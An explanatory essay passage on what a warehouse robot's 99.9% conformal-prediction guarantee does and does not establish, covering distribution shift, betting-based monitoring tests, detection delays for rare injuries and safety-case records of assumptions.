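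A robot that ignored its sensors could achieve the same coverage. On 999 occasions out of 1,000, chosen at random, it would draw a circle the size of the warehouse and stand still inside it. On the remaining occasion, it would draw no circle and drive on. The buyer should therefore ask how large the circles are and how many shelves the robot moves in an hour. A radius of 0.8 metres passes this check if the aisles are wide enough for the robot to get past.

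Adaptive rules need closer inspection because their long-run average coverage can be right even though, at some moments, the robot's prediction set is almost certain to miss the outcome. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, with i.i.d. data and a fixed step size, the chance that the next set contains the outcome comes arbitrarily close to 0%, and also to 100%, infinitely often. If the step size shrinks at a suitable rate and the prediction model stabilizes, coverage converges to the target, but smaller steps also make the rule slower to respond to a later change.

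Some guarantees are too precise to be distribution-free. Suppose the robot's stopping distance varies by 40 centimetres between stops at the same load, speed and floor temperature, but the company offers a 95% interval only 2 centimetres wide for the average at any exact combination of these conditions. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, if such conditions vary continuously, any distribution-free 95% interval for the average must also contain the individual outcome at least 95% of the time. A 2-centimetre interval is too narrow to do that, so the company must be assuming something more, probably that similar conditions have similar averages. The assumption may well be reasonable, but the brochure should state it.

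### From missed positions to injuries

The company guarantees predictions of where people will be, but the buyer wants to prevent injuries. The two are related by

chance of a collision ≤ chance of a miss + chance of a collision without a miss.

The 99.9% figure limits only the first term on the right. Suppose there are 2,000 encounters a day, the predictions miss on one in 1,000, and one miss in 100 ends in a collision. Misses then cause a collision about every 50 days. If the brakes also fail on one encounter in 10,000 and each failure ends in a collision, that adds one every five days, however good the predictions are. The figure also doesn't measure severity, since a single miss could lead to a brushed sleeve or a crushed foot.

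In their survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues make the same point about prediction in general, that accuracy alone doesn't establish safety. They describe a hypothetical robot that loses track of an obstacle hidden from view. Its model predicts a clear path, its planner chooses that path, and a delay in carrying out the command leaves too little time to stop. Testing the prediction model alone would not show how these faults combine.

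If the engineers discarded nothing, the company can defend a narrower claim than most buyers would take from the brochure. It can say that, at a random moment in an encounter like those in its test warehouse in March, a person will be within 0.8 metres of the predicted position with probability at least 99.9%, averaged over possible calibration samples.

### How much damage a small shift can do

The buyer's warehouse will never be exactly like the company's, so the next step is to find out how much a difference could matter. That depends on how engineers measure the difference.

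Total variation, which appeared earlier in the bound on lost coverage, is the largest change in the probability of any event. If it is 0.01, at most 1% of the probability has moved, and in the worst case all of it has moved to failures. A failure rate of one in a million can then rise to

0.000001 + 0.01 = 0.010001,

or about 1 in 100. This could happen if 1% of the encounters in the new warehouse involved contractors in reflective jackets that the robot's sensors could not see. The other 99% could be exactly as before.

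Another way to measure a shift in distribution is by the largest factor by which any event's probability increases. Failure is itself an event, so if that factor is at most ten, a failure rate of one in a million can rise to at most one in 100,000.

| Limit on the shift | Failure rate that was 1 in 1,000,000 | Miss rate that was 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| No event becomes more than ten times likelier | At most 1 in 100,000 | At most 1% |
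| At most 1% of the probability moves | At most about 1 in 100 | At most 1.1% |

The two limits are nearly the same for the brochure's 0.1% but differ by a factor of 1,000 for the rarer failure. A small total variation therefore gives little assurance when the failure is rare. To show from total variation alone that the failure rate stays below 2 in a million, the company would have to know that less than a millionth of the probability had moved, which it could hardly check without millions of encounters.

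Engineers can sometimes justify a limit on the factor by planning which conditions to test. Suppose a tenth of the recorded encounters were at night. Even if a customer works only at night, no event becomes more than ten times likelier, provided that the customer's nights resemble the recorded ones. This shift could move up to 90% of the probability and still raise the failure rate no more than tenfold. If the company had recorded no encounters at night, it could not put any limit on the increase. It therefore helps to give each foreseeable condition a reasonable share of the tests, even if it is rare in ordinary use. There is no limit on the factor for conditions that nobody foresaw, such as the reflective jackets.

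### Betting against exchangeability

While the robots are working, the company can also test whether its main assumption still holds. *Betting on Moments* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) describes conformal test martingales, a family of tests in which an imaginary gambler bets that the data are not exchangeable.

After each encounter, the test ranks the new error among all the errors so far and converts the rank into a number p between 0 and 1. An unusually large error gives a small p. If the encounters are exchangeable and the test breaks ties at random, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, regardless of the earlier values of p.

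Suppose the gambler starts with a capital of 1. When p is below 0.5, the capital grows by half, and otherwise it halves. On exchangeable data the two results are equally likely, so the expected capital after a bet is

0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1

times the capital before it. The game is fair, and the gambler can never go into debt. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance that the capital in such a game ever reaches C times its starting value is at most 1/C. If it reaches 100, the company can reject exchangeability at the 1% level. The limit on false alarms holds however long the test runs, so the company can look at the result after every encounter. An ordinary significance test would produce more and more false alarms if someone repeated it in this way.

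After a real change, the capital can grow quickly. If 90% of new errors fall in the larger half, it multiplies by about 1.34 per encounter and grows from 1 to 100 in about 16 encounters. But with these fixed stakes, the capital typically shrinks by 13% per encounter on exchangeable data. If the change came after 1,000 encounters, almost no capital would be left to bet.

A widely used test called the Simple Jumper deals with this by dividing the capital among five strategies, one of which never bets. After each case it redistributes a small share of the capital equally among the five, so a strategy that is starting to win always has some capital to bet. Its bets gain or lose in proportion to how high or low p is, so it can detect only a change in the average of p. If half the encounters become calmer and the other half more erratic, the values of p can cluster near 0 and 1 without changing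 their average, and the Simple Jumper may never raise an alarm. Hallberg Szabadváry adds strategies that bet on other patterns, including one that uses the polynomial 6p² − 6p + 1. This polynomial is highest when p is near 0 or 1, so the strategy wins when extreme errors become more common.

### Why a silent test proves little about rare events

Ville's inequality limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the test will notice a real change in time. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove a limit on how fast any test can be. They consider tests that raise a false alarm with probability at most α and are certain to detect a real difference eventually. For i.i.d. data, the average number of cases before the alarm is at least

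ln(1/α) / D,

where D is the relative entropy described earlier, here between the new distribution and the old one.

Suppose the rate of injuries rises from 1 in 1,000,000 encounters to 1 in 100,000. D is then about 0.000014, and at the 1% level the bound is

4.6 / 0.000014 ≈ 330,000 encounters.

At 2,000 encounters a day, this takes more than five months, and about three people will have been hurt by then. No test that uses only injury records can do better on average, even if the old rate is known exactly. Five months without an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the rate hasn't risen tenfold.

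Much larger jumps are easier to detect, but only after someone is injured. If the rate rose to 1 in 100, the first injury would usually be enough to raise the alarm. The company can get earlier warning by testing prediction errors and near misses, which are far more common. This works only if the change that causes injuries also affects those errors. If the robot doesn't detect people in reflective jackets, it makes no prediction for them and records no error.

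A monitor can also mislead when the system learns from the same errors that the monitor tests. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models that forecast data such as electricity use, traffic and weather. Each forecast covered the next 96 time steps. An added program used recent errors to keep correcting the forecasts, while a betting test monitored those errors. Consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 outcomes, so their errors depend on one another even when nothing in the world has changed.

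To isolate this effect, Han and colleagues ran a simulation with no change to detect and a forecaster that was already correct. A test at the 5% level raised an alarm in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when forecasts shared no outcomes, as expected, but in 58 or 59 when consecutive forecasts shared outcomes. The errors were indeed not exchangeable in the second case, but an engineer would have looked for a change that had never happened. Using only forecasts made 96 steps apart restored the guarantee.

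The opposite failure, missing a lasting change, is more worrying for safety. Han and colleagues found that the correcting program adapted to such a change within 96 steps. Its errors then returned to normal, but an uncorrected copy's errors stayed high. A company could therefore run an unmodified copy of its prediction model alongside the one that learns and test the copy's errors, using one error per encounter to avoid overlap.

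### Keeping a record of the assumptions

The answers to the six questions can go out of date, and safety engineers have a standard place to record them, called a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), published by researchers at the University of York, extends the practice to all AI systems, from narrow tools to general-purpose models. It keeps older norms such as sensitivity to context and traceability, which means being able to follow each claim back to its evidence.

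The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, as quoted in slides by the security consultancy NCC Group (2026), defines an assurance argument as one that links evidence and assumptions to a claim "under a given context". The argument is valid only if the claim must be true whenever all the premises are. By the standard's definition, the brochure makes a claim but gives no argument, because it doesn't mention the evidence (the 999 encounters), an assumption (exchangeability) or the context (the test warehouse).

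SACE, guidance from the University of York on autonomous systems, starts with the operating context. Developers define what the system will do on its own, then define and validate the conditions in which it will do it. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that this work must continue after deployment. A self-driving car that passed its tests under certain conditions must keep checking whether those conditions still hold and work out how any change affects safety. Zou also warns that simulators, monitors and safety cases may rest on different assumptions about the same system. For instance, the robot's simulator might set people's maximum walking speed at 1.5 metres per second, while its safety case sets it at 2.

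For the warehouse robot, part of such a record could look like this:

| Assumption | Check during use | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters resemble those recorded in March | Betting test on one error per encounter | Slow all the robots and record new encounters |
| At most 5% of encounters are close crossings | Weekly count from the robots' logs | Calculate a separate radius for close crossings |
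| The sensors detect all clothing that people wear on site | Trial with every new uniform or jacket | Keep anyone wearing it out of the aisles |
| The robot can stop before it enters a circle | Brake test at the start of each shift | Take the robot out of service |

The third row might have prevented the accident with the contractors, but only if someone had thought of clothing. A record is also useful when an assumption stops holding as a company grows. If Waymo's safety case had listed fleet size as an assumption, the company would have had a reason to review its confirmation checks as it added cars.

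Researchers don't consider the existing methods sufficient for AI. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, analyse why assurance arguments for autonomous systems remain uncertain and propose extensions that might reduce the gaps. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, note that the development of general-purpose AI can be too complex for methods that assume a specific context. If the warehouse robot took spoken orders through a language model, for example, nobody could complete the table, because the robot's context would include anything a worker might say to it.

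### Why distribution-free methods are still worth using

A rival company might fit a bell curve to its robot's errors along the aisle and set the margin at 3.29 standard deviations, which should miss 0.1% of the time. If the errors actually follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, the margin misses about 1% of the time, even though the warehouse hasn't changed. Conformal prediction would keep the average miss rate at or below 0.1% on the same data. The rival's margin relies on the same assumption as the company's, and also on the errors following a bell curve.

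A claim with fewer assumptions is also easier to check. The betting test partly addresses Barber's worry about tests that rest on further assumptions, because its limit on false alarms assumes only exchangeability, the property being tested. An alarm is therefore hard to dismiss, though the absence of one is weak evidence that exchangeability holds.

The loss of precision can be small. Vovk restates a result by Nouretdinov, V'yugin and Gammerman in a form closer to practice: any method whose prediction sets are valid for all i.i.d. data can be converted into a conformal one without losing much efficiency. So a company that is willing to assume i.i.d. data, but nothing about the shape of their distribution, has little to gain by looking beyond conformal methods. Vovk is certain that the i.i.d. assumption is very limited and unsure whether it is the best place to start, but he is impressed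 by the algorithms researchers have built on it and the ways they have found to relax it.

In practice, this lets the warehouse company concentrate on one assumption. It could record encounters in the buyer's own aisles, include night shifts and contractors, and record again when the layout changes. For a target of one miss in a million, though, it will have to collect about a million encounters or assume something more, such as a maximum walking speed and a minimum braking force, which the buyer can at least measure.
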